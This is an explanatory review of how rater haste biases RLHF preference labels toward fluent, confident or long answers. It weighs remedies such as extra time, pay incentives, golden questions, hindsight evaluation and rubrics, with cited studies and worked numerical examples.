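# Designing rating tasks to counter hasty human judgments in preference data

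## How preference labels are made and what quick judgments get wrong

Preference data are records of which answer people judged better among answers to the same prompt from one or more AI models. Developers use them to train chat models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater, someone the developer pays or asks to judge answers, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The recorded pick is a preference label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the chat model to write answers that score highly.

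Raters often decide quickly, and quick decisions tend to favour answers that read smoothly, sound confident or are long. Much of the work on this problem focuses on changing the rating protocol, meaning the instructions, time, scale, interface, pay and assistance that raters get. Researchers have tried giving raters more time, giving them a rubric (written criteria) or a checklist (criteria split into yes-or-no questions), asking them to mark errors in the text, changing the scale, and showing them AI-written critiques. Other researchers think this effort is misplaced and would rather correct the labels after collection or have an AI model produce them.

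### From a prompt to a reward score

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how preference labels were made for an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA. The prompts came from collections of real chatbot conversations, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Three to five raters then judged each pair independently. They either chose a score from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero, or declared that neither answer was valid, and they justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use a language model.

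Wang and colleagues then filtered the scores. They dropped a comparison if any rater had found neither answer valid. For each remaining comparison, they kept the three scores closest to one another. They discarded the comparison if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. The three closest scores average −1.67, so the label becomes −2, meaning Response 1 is better. The filter discards the +3 whether it came from a careless rater or from the only one who looked up a fact that the other four accepted without checking.

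The reward model needs a rule that turns such choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward model gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B), which can be any numbers. The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1: P = σ(r(A) − r(B)). Raters pick A 50% of the time when the difference is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Solving for the difference gives the score gap that a given split of votes implies: r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)).

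*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Training then adjusted the reward model to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.11 if the reward model gives the chosen answer a 90% chance, and 2.30 if it gives that answer a 10% chance. In the last stage, the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chat model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. This stage can amplify a small gap in reward between answers.

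The formula doesn't include how long the rater looked or why they chose as they did. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard assumption that feedback is a function of the human's desires, the example and random noise. Under this assumption, a hurried mistake has to count as noise, which is fine as long as such mistakes are random.

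### What a hurried rater looks at

In survey research, satisficing means settling on the first acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. A rater satisfices by choosing whichever response seems good enough on a first reading, perhaps without reading to the end. The pay often encourages this. Casper and colleagues note that raters paid per example have a reason to cut corners, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of how researchers measure agreement, adds that under a flat fee, slow, careful raters earn the least per hour.

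A satisficing rater is drawn to cues that are visible within seconds, such as fluency, confidence and length. Checking whether a dose, a date or a line of code is right may take ten minutes and an outside source. The quick cues are hard to give up because they are sometimes informative, since a garbled answer is often a bad one.

In an early case from OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on 60,000 human comparisons to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues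 suspected that some raters simply checked whether a summary was copied, which is quick to do. Copying did track accuracy (29 of the 30 news summaries the team checked were accurate), but relying on it also taught the model to copy, which nobody had asked for.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured the cues more directly. They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most from four language models of the time and the rest human-written references. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether it contained each of ten kinds of error. The researchers then used a Lasso regression, a linear fit that drops predictors of little use, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Six kinds lowered it, refusing to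 answer most of all. Factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt had a far smaller effect, although in a news summary these are arguably the worst of the ten. The four kinds with no estimated effect were also very rare, so the result does not show that raters are indifferent to them.

In a second experiment Hosking and colleagues varied the tone. They put a hidden instruction before each prompt, telling the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", or else "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or with simple or complex language, and they left some prompts without any such instruction. Crowdworkers marked errors in the resulting 1,500 answers, and the three researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. For factual errors, with refusals left out, the rates were:

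| Tone of the answers | Answers that crowdworkers marked as false | Answers that the researchers marked as false |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the answers where the researchers found the most. Inconsistency with the prompt followed a similar pattern, while complex language barely affected the crowdworkers' factuality marks. The researchers' error rates are rough because the 300 answers were split over five conditions, about sixty in each, and the people who checked them also held the hypothesis being tested. Tone also changed the content of the answers, since the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. These limitations don't readily explain why the crowdworkers marked fewer errors as the researchers found more.

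Raters seem to have been paying attention. When Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers to a different prompt, raters scored them lower over 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer either of those things. A bad first impression seems to have affected their judgments of unrelated qualities. Lack of time may also have contributed. Raters earned £0.30 for scoring a pair of answers and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and their median pay was above £13 an hour. If that median held for both tasks, raters typically spent under three minutes checking two answers for every error type on the list, with instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia.

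Overall scores also correlated with rated assertiveness at 0.68, though good answers may just sound more assured. Raters preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. A trained model showed weak signs of the same bias toward assertiveness. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a competing model rated equal in quality, but the two models differed in many other ways.

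The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, told raters to focus on substance. Only 5.9% of the raters' written justifications mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned features such as agreement with the user. This is some evidence that good guidelines help, but weaker evidence that raters weren't swayed by superficial cues, because a rater persuaded by a confident tone will write that the answer was correct.

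### Mistakes that averaging removes and mistakes that it keeps

Quick judgments do lasting damage when they lead raters to favour the same wrong answer. If the mistakes are random, adding raters corrects them. Suppose one answer is right and the other wrong, and each rater independently picks the right one 70% of the time. A majority of nine raters is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of 99 is almost always right. A reward model that fits the individual votes also favours the right answer, learning a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

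Now suppose the wrong answer is more fluent, so 60% of raters prefer it. This is a shared error, meaning that most raters make the same mistake. A majority of nine picks the wrong answer about 73% of the time, and a majority of 99 about 98% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in the wrong answer's favour, and more votes only make that estimate more precise. If the developer trains on nine-rater majorities instead of single votes, the gap grows to about 1.0 over many pairs of this kind, because majority voting amplifies whichever preference most raters share.

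Real labels contain both random errors and errors that raters share. In the labelling experiments of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more of the things they were looking for when those things were rare. Pooling their verdicts removed the random errors, so crowds made fewer errors than individuals in most conditions, but it didn't remove the shared tendency to miss rare things.

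In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a rater in RLHF data who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also found that inconsistent raters can lean in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is evidence against the assumption that careless labels cancel out, although harm ratings are not judgments of answer quality and the consistent raters are not necessarily the correct ones.

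### Why agreement does not show that labels are correct

Developers usually lack gold labels, which are judgments trusted as correct because they come from a reliable source such as unit tests or careful experts. Instead, they report inter-rater agreement, often as Cohen's kappa, κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

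Selecting raters by how often they agree can favor a team whose majority labels are less accurate. For example, two teams might each consist of raters who are right on 70% of pairs. In the first team, mistakes are independent, so two raters agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs (κ ≈ 0.16), and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. In the second team, all the raters follow the same cue, which points to the better answer on 70% of pairs. They always agree (κ = 1), but their majority is right only 70% of the time.

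Filtering also makes agreement figures harder to interpret. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a κ of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered HelpSteer2-Preference and 0.890 for their own data. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter. Recruitment and quality control may well have helped, but removing disagreement raises agreement regardless of the quality of the labels.

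James points out that agreement shows reliability (raters apply a scheme consistently) but not validity (they measure the right thing), and warns that tight deadlines can inflate agreement by pushing raters towards the same superficial judgment. *NepPlural* (2026), a study of comments on Nepali migration, gives an example with AI models as the labellers. When asked which persona each comment expressed, the models agreed with one another more than native speakers did, yet scored only 0.47 to 0.50 out of 1 against the human gold labels. They confidently assigned personas to 116 comments in which people saw none.

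### Rival diagnoses

Researchers who agree that quick judgments can produce wrong labels still disagree about why. The simplest explanation is that raters could identify the better answer but don't take the time. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

The question put to raters may be too vague. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 2022 project, which mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, with DeepMind's project of the same year, which asked about violations of particular rules. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall scores reflected specific errors more closely when the raters first went through a list of them, so the question seems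 to shape the judgment. Or the scale may not suit the judgment. Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose among answers because raters struggled to give consistent absolute scores.

Raters may also make mistakes because they lack the ability to judge the work. Casper and colleagues class mistakes from limited time and attention as tractable, but treat people's failure to evaluate difficult work, even with full information and extended time, as a fundamental limit of RLHF. If they are right, giving raters more time will not fix errors in the hardest comparisons.

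The remaining view is that bias should be corrected after the ratings are collected. Raters will always be somewhat biased, and a statistical model with terms for each rater and each item might estimate and remove that bias more cheaply than a new protocol could prevent it. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that such models exist, but object that they can't recover a preference from a rating if the rater had none.

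## The case for giving raters more time

The simplest remedy for hasty judgments is to give raters more time. This assumes that raters can already tell which answer is better, but judge by surface features because they are hurried. If so, the same people will produce better labels when they have more time. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that haste is the whole problem, but they still list time pressure among the things that encourage snap judgments.

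If hurried raters rely on how well an answer reads, extra time should help most when the worse answer reads better, as when it is confident but false. It should help little when the better answer also reads better, and not at all when there is nothing to judge, as with two replies to "Hello".

### What "more time" can mean

A developer can ease time pressure in several ways. Raising a time limit helps only raters who were reaching it. A minimum time, such as a submit button that stays grey for the first minute, affects only raters who would have finished sooner, and they may open another tab while they wait instead of reading. Removing the limit lets a rater spend ten minutes on a difficult pair and twenty seconds on an easy one, but the rater still decides whether to spend that long on the difficult pair.

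How long raters spend on each pair depends on how they are paid. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) distinguishes flat-rate pay (the same sum for each completed task), time-adjusted pay and quality-adjusted pay, and notes that the flat rate remains the most popular, partly because most crowdsourcing platforms offer it by default. At a flat rate of 50 cents a pair, even with no time limit, a rater who spends two minutes on each pair earns $15 an hour, and one who spends five minutes earns $6. Hourly pay removes this penalty for slowness but gives raters no reason to use the time well. Quality-adjusted pay does, but the developer must then be able to tell good labels from bad ones.

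### Experiments that varied the time

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, built a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that averaged nearly 4,000 words. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they gave each one to five timed readers. A timed reader saw the question and its four options, then pressed a button to reveal the text and had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and the reader had 5 seconds to answer. Other readers read the whole text with no time limit.

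On 49.9% of the questions, most of the timed readers chose the wrong answer. On a sample of 367 questions, the majority vote of three new readers with no time limit was right 93.5% of the time. On the questions in that sample that most of the timed readers had answered wrongly, it was right 89.1% of the time. Indifference doesn't explain the gap, because the timed readers earned a bonus for each correct answer and did well above chance on questions that the researchers had planted to check their effort.

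However, the experiment's design widened the gap between timed and untimed readers. Question writers earned bonuses for questions that timed readers missed and untimed readers got right, and the researchers discarded questions on which untimed readers reached no majority. The timed readers also could not have read 4,000 words in 40 seconds. The experiment shows that people judge badly when the time limit stops them from reading the material. It provides little evidence about what a third or fourth minute adds for a rater who has already read both answers.

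It also leaves open whether haste produced shared errors. If five readers guess blindly among four options, a majority will be wrong on about 90% of questions, so most timed readers can miss a question even if no particular wrong option attracts them. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the text, an obvious shortcut, would have been right 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. In preference rating, by contrast, fluency and confidence are cues that pull many raters toward the same response.

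In another task, time limits improved the overall quality of judgments. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers, with and without a time limit, whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Quality, measured by agreement with the collection's editorial reference labels, was highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

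*Crowdsourcing Relevance*, a doctoral thesis by Maddalena that draws on the same experiments, suggests that too much time may invite distraction or attract lazy workers. A time limit would improve each person's work if spare time lets attention wander. But if people looking for easy money choose tasks without a limit, adding one changes who takes the task, and a developer with a fixed, vetted team would gain nothing from it.

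The two results are compatible if accuracy rises until people have seen what the judgment depends on, then levels off or slips. Half a minute may be enough to see whether a document is about a given topic, but 40 seconds is far too short for a question that depends on a whole story. Neither experiment collected preference labels, so we can only infer where accuracy would level off for raters comparing two chatbot answers. That point probably varies widely between pairs, since one comparison may depend on tone and the next on whether a proof is valid.

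### How preference raters spend their time

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied how preference raters spend their time. They recruited 300 people and collected three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The text was blurry except where the rater held the mouse, so the mouse's path roughly recorded what the rater read and for how long. They paid each rater a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

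A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words, even after the researchers excluded the longest tenth of the items. At an ordinary reading speed of around 240 words a minute, a rater would need about a minute and a half to read them before checking anything. The limit of 25 to 30 seconds that worked best for search relevance would end before the rater had finished reading.

Even with these fairly short texts, raters often made up their minds before the end. They skipped few words near the beginning of an answer and more as it continued, especially in the answer they later rejected. They could easily have missed a serious mistake in the last paragraph of the answer they preferred, or a correction in the last paragraph of the other one.

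Raters reread some of the text in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected answer in 25.4%. Of the raters who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, which De Langis and colleagues read as a final confirmation before submitting. If so, raters given extra time will spend some of it confirming a first impression, which is not much use when that impression is wrong. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of both answers, which would direct attention to the text that raters tend to skip.

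Raters agreed more often when they reread, but less often when they read slowly. Pairs who agreed had spent an average of 315 milliseconds per word on the answers, compared with 338 for pairs who disagreed. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers also disagreed more often. The results for slow reading and switching seem at first to suggest that long deliberation makes judgments worse.

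Item difficulty could produce the same pattern even if time helps. Suppose that half the items are easy, and raters read them at 300 milliseconds per word and pick the better answer 90% of the time. On the other half, which are hard, raters slow down to 350 milliseconds per word and pick the better answer 55% of the time, instead of the 50% they would manage at the faster speed. Two raters then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the easy items and 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the hard ones, so most agreements come from easy items and most disagreements from hard ones. The average reading time per word is about 319 milliseconds for raters who agree and 337 for raters who disagree. These averages are close to the figures that de Langis and colleagues found, even though slowing down improved the labels in this example.

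The link between rereading and agreement is also hard to interpret. Rereading may help people judge, careful people may both reread and judge well, or raters may decide quickly when one response is clearly better and then glance back at their choice. To separate these explanations, a study would have to randomly assign raters different amounts of time on the same pairs and score their judgments against gold labels instead of against one another.

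Researchers can also use timing data to look for suspiciously fast raters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories written by AI models, answering six questions about each pair. Their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. A pair of stories came to more than 1,000 words, so the fastest student was typically reading at nearly 600 words a minute, even if answering the questions took no time. The researchers kept this student's ratings, partly because the student was an English major and a professional reader. Leaving the student out also moved the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, while leaving out some of the slower students moved them by up to 4.1.

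This is weak reassurance, because a student who flipped a coin for every pair could have passed the same test. Dropping one of seven raters shifts the average by a sixth of the distance between that rater and the average. The group preferred the stories from the reasoning models 55.2% of the time, and a coin-flipper would have preferred them about 50% of the time, so leaving that student out would have moved the result by about 0.9 points. Agreement among the seven students was close to chance and there were no gold labels, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the fast reader judged well. The ratings do show that one fast rater need not distort an average, but they don't show whether the labels on individual pairs are any good.

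### Paying for care

If flat pay is what makes raters hurry, a developer can try to pay for care directly. Care is hard to observe, though, and a preference label often has no agreed right answer to check it against. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model the problem with a single number η (eta), the share of pairs that a rater treats carefully. On those pairs the rater's choice follows the preferences of the population. On the rest the rater flips a coin:

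P(rater picks A) = η·p + (1 − η)/2

Suppose a careful rater picks A with probability 0.7, and raters are careful 60% of the time and choose at random otherwise. A then gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62% of the votes. The reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns from these votes falls from about 0.85 to 0.49, but A still wins. This kind of carelessness only weakens the signal, and collecting more votes makes up for it.

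Treating careless judgments as coin flips is a strong assumption. Suppose the worse answer is more fluent, and careless raters go by fluency, so they pick the better answer only 20% of the time. If half the judgments are careless and the other half are careful and correct 70% of the time, the better answer gets 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45% of the votes and loses. More votes won't correct this error, because the careless raters share it. The case for slowing raters down is strongest when they share a bias like this, which the model leaves out.

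To estimate η, a developer can have an expert label some of the same pairs and see how often the rater agrees. This takes many checks when many pairs are close calls, because even careful people often disagree on those. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, telling committed raters from less committed ones would take roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. They propose showing raters some pairs twice instead. A careful rater should usually make the same choice again, while one who picks at random will do so half the time. This costs less and doesn't require the rater and the expert to have the same tastes. But it won't catch a rater who relies steadily on a superficial cue, such as always picking the longer answer, because that rater will also be perfectly consistent.

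The developer can then tie pay to the estimate. Under a binary contract, raters get a bonus if their measured quality passes a threshold. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to measured quality. Liu and colleagues compare each with an ideal arrangement in which the developer can see effort directly. With n monitored labels, the developer's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and 1/n under the linear one. If these rates hold at such small numbers, going from 25 monitored labels to 100 would cut the shortfall to about 42% of its former size under the binary contract and 25% under the linear one. The binary contract improves more slowly because, as monitoring becomes more accurate, raters need less of a safety margin to be sure of the bonus and can let their effort drop towards the threshold.

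A common way to monitor raters is to plant golden questions, items with a known answer that the rater can't tell apart from ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions need near-certain answers, so that raters aren't penalised for legitimate disagreement, and the same format as the rest of the work, so that raters can't save their effort for them. To find suitable pairs with little effort, they pick those on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that human experts could then screen the candidates.

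They tried this with 90 raters on the recruitment platform Prolific. Each rater chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both of those right. For 45 raters the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. The researchers then compared accuracy on the remaining seven pairs:

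| Type of golden question | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| States which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated better raters from worse ones somewhat more sharply. The advantage is about four percentage points on a seven-question test, or less than a third of a question per rater, so it could easily change in a larger sample. More importantly, every rater faced golden questions and could earn the bonus. Without a group that had neither, the experiment can't show that the incentive made anyone more careful. It does show that golden questions help to sort raters, which is useful for deciding whom to keep.

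Golden questions can also fail to detect hasty judgment. The experiment used only pairs with fairly clear answers, and it counted a choice as accurate if it matched the dataset's existing label. A rater can answer such pairs correctly and still judge harder ones by fluency. If the reward model that picks the golden questions was trained on hurried labels, its confidence may reflect the same superficial features that sway the raters, and the bonus would then reward the habit the developer wants to remove. Having experts verify the answers would reduce this risk, especially if they also wrote some pairs in which the worse answer reads better.

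Paying raters to agree carries a similar risk. The untimed readers in *QuALITY* earned more than half their pay in bonuses for answers that matched the majority. This worked well for questions with one defensible answer and readers who could consult the whole text. But a preference rater who expects others to favour the longer answer would earn more by favouring it too.

### Judging after the consequences are known

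All these measures ask raters to judge an answer from its text. Hindsight evaluation instead postpones the judgment until raters can see what happened when someone acted on the answer. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a shop stocks a cable. The assistant confidently says yes in one answer, and in the other it says that the shop's website doesn't list the cable. The confident answer looks more helpful on a first reading, but a rater who learns that the user drove to the shop and came back without the cable will probably choose the other.

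The delay matters here because it gives the rater new information. The rater could not have learned what was on the shelf by spending ten more minutes on the two answers. Hindsight could therefore help with errors caused by haste and also with errors that even a patient rater can't detect by reading.

Real consequences are slow to arrive and often hard to trace to one answer. A developer can instead have an AI model simulate what would probably happen next and show that to the rater. This is much faster, but the label then depends on the simulation. If the simulation wrongly shows the shop stocking the cable, the simulated user buys one, and the rater has more reason than before to prefer the false answer. Hindsight also helps little with an explanation of a historical event or a poem, where nothing observable follows from the answer. And good advice sometimes turns out badly, so a rater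 who sees one unlucky outcome may mark down an answer that was the best one available at the time.

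## The case for rubrics and checklists

Extra time improves a label only if the rater spends it on the right question. Supporters of rubrics think "which answer is better?" is too vague, so raters tend to answer an easier question, such as which answer reads better, and may do so even when given more time.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when raters disagree because they interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, the developer should fix the question. Differences in values may instead call for models that adapt to different people.

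### Three ways to make the question specific

The loosest kind of rubric is a set of general guidelines with an order of priority. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. A helpful answer uses clear language and doesn't ramble, and a truthful one corrects a false premise in the question. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. Raters were to prefer a less truthful or harmless answer only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject wasn't high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

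When OpenAI collected the training labels, however, it told raters to put helpfulness first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the alternative required difficult design decisions, which the team left for later. The reward model therefore learned from labels based on a different order of priorities from the one raters used to judge the finished chat model. Two conscientious teams could label the same pair of responses in opposite ways if each followed a different one of these orders.

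OpenAI also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate about how someone might use the answer. The team replaced this question with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

DeepMind built a rating task around narrow questions to train Sparrow, a chat model that could search the web (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). The researchers wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each rater saw one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies. DeepMind then trained Sparrow using one reward model that predicted rule violations and others that predicted these picks. Many of the raters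 who picked the best reply had never worked on the rules, so they may have rewarded replies that broke one.

The most specific form is a checklist written for a single prompt. If the prompt asks for a Spanish translation, the items might be "Is the text in Spanish?" and "Is it an accurate and complete translation?" *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of having an AI model write such lists. In the direct method, the model lists the requirements from the prompt alone. In the candidate-based method, the model also gets several answers of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. Comparing the two by hand on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred the candidate-based list 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. People writing a checklist could also read a few bad answers first.

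### A wrong dose, judged with and without a checklist

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child who weighs 20 kg, and the dose on the leaflet is 15 mg per kilogram. The right dose is 300 mg. One answer is warm and well organised and covers how long to wait between doses and when to call a doctor, but it gives the dose as 450 mg. The other contains only "15 × 20 = 300 mg". A rater who judges the answers overall will probably prefer the first, unless they stop to do the multiplication.

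A checklist forces the rater to look at the dose. To turn the ticks into a score, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies item j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the item's weight. They gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The table applies these weights to the dosing question, alongside equal weights and a set in which the dose counts five times as much as any other item.

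| Item | Fluent answer (450 mg) | Plain answer (300 mg) | Equal weights | Category weights | Dose-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose as 300 mg | No | Yes | 1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Shows the calculation | No | Yes | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Says how long to wait between doses | Yes | No | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Says when to call a doctor | Yes | No | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Is friendly and easy to read | Yes | No | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
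| **Score of the fluent answer** | | | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| **Score of the plain answer** | | | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, a rater can fill in every item correctly and still produce the wrong label, because the fluent answer gets three ticks for less important items and the plain answer gets only two ticks. The category weights produce an exact tie. If the other weights stay the same, the plain answer scores higher only when the dose item's weight is above 1.0.

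The longer the list, the less a single serious error lowers the score. Gunjal and colleagues print a seven-item rubric for a case in which a patient's blood is dangerously acidic. The formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends about 150 over the first four hours because correcting too fast is risky. With the weights from their experiments (0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall), an answer that recommended the wrong amount but satisfied the other six items would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A developer who thinks a wrong dose should disqualify an answer needs a rule separate from the weighted average, such as a score of zero for any answer that fails that item.

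Someone also has to work out that the dose is 300 mg, and the checklist moves this work from the rater to the person or model that writes the items. If the writer gets the dose wrong, every rater who trusts the list will make the same mistake.

### Results with human raters

In the most direct test, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with an early version of their model. In half of them people tried to make the model break one specific rule, and in the other half they tried to make it say anything harmful. For every rule, two new raters then judged whether the model had broken it in each conversation. They also judged whether the model had broken a general rule against harmful statements. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) for whether the model had broken any of the specific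 harm rules and 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) for the general rule. The intervals do not overlap. Some of the gain may come from asking more questions instead of better ones, since the verdict on the specific rules combines several judgments and the verdict on the general rule is a single judgment.

The people looking for harm in general had all the specific harm rules in their instructions, but they were less likely to get the model to break particular rules. This was especially true of the rule about financial advice, which they seem not to have thought of. If raters overlook criteria in the same way, listing the criteria in the guidelines will help less than asking a separate question about each.

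Glaese and colleagues also trained two classifiers to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. They gave one the text of each rule and trained the other only to predict "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier given the rules had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random violation above a random harmless conversation) of 0.85, against 0.77 for the other. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. This suggests that collapsing rule-by-rule labels into a single verdict loses information. It doesn't show that rule-by-rule labels are more accurate than general ones, because both classifiers were trained on data from the same rule-by-rule labels. The two classifiers also differed in design, which may explain part of the gap.

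Better wording seems to help experts too. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), three experts judged each pair of answers to prompts about images, saying whether each answer was correct and which was better. In pilot rounds, some raters had flagged debatable points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and spelled out what counted as an error of vision, reasoning or knowledge. All three experts then agreed on 75% of correctness verdicts, up from 61%, and the rate of non-disagreement about which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%. The researchers were offering experts $250 an hour, so low pay probably doesn't explain the earlier disagreement.

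Because this was a before-and-after comparison, practice or other changes between rounds may account for some of the improvement. The figures also aren't corrected for chance agreement. If raters told to overlook minor faults passed 80% of answers instead of 50%, three raters passing answers at random at those rates would be unanimous 52% of the time instead of 25%. The published instructions also define a reasoning error as accurate reasoning with a consistent final answer, evidently by mistake. If the experts saw that wording, they must have followed the intended meaning instead.

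In the same project, the researchers gave experts exam and maths answers that had reached the right result and asked the narrower question of whether the reasoning was sound throughout. They discarded about 40% of the samples because the experts found flaws. A rater who checked only the final result would have passed these flawed samples.

Some evidence also suggests that people's overall scores don't follow their own criteria. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) found that many checklist items with little relation to human scores still overlapped with items that people had written for the same task. Three language-processing specialists gave the scores on a 1-to-5 scale, and their ratings correlated at only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones. The specialists may have judged by something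 other than the criteria, or they may have weighted the criteria differently.

### When an AI model applies the rubric

Furuhashi and colleagues mainly studied AI judges, and asked when a checklist is worth using. They cite Cook and colleagues (2024) for the finding that AI-written checklists bring such judges closer to human verdicts. Each of eight AI judges voted ten times on every pair of answers, and the researchers then tried applying a checklist only where the votes split. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but it made no significant difference when the judges scored single answers.

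A developer could do the same with human raters, collecting a few quick judgments on each pair and using the checklist only when raters disagree. This would save effort, but it would miss the pairs where every rater accepts the fluent answer with the wrong dose.

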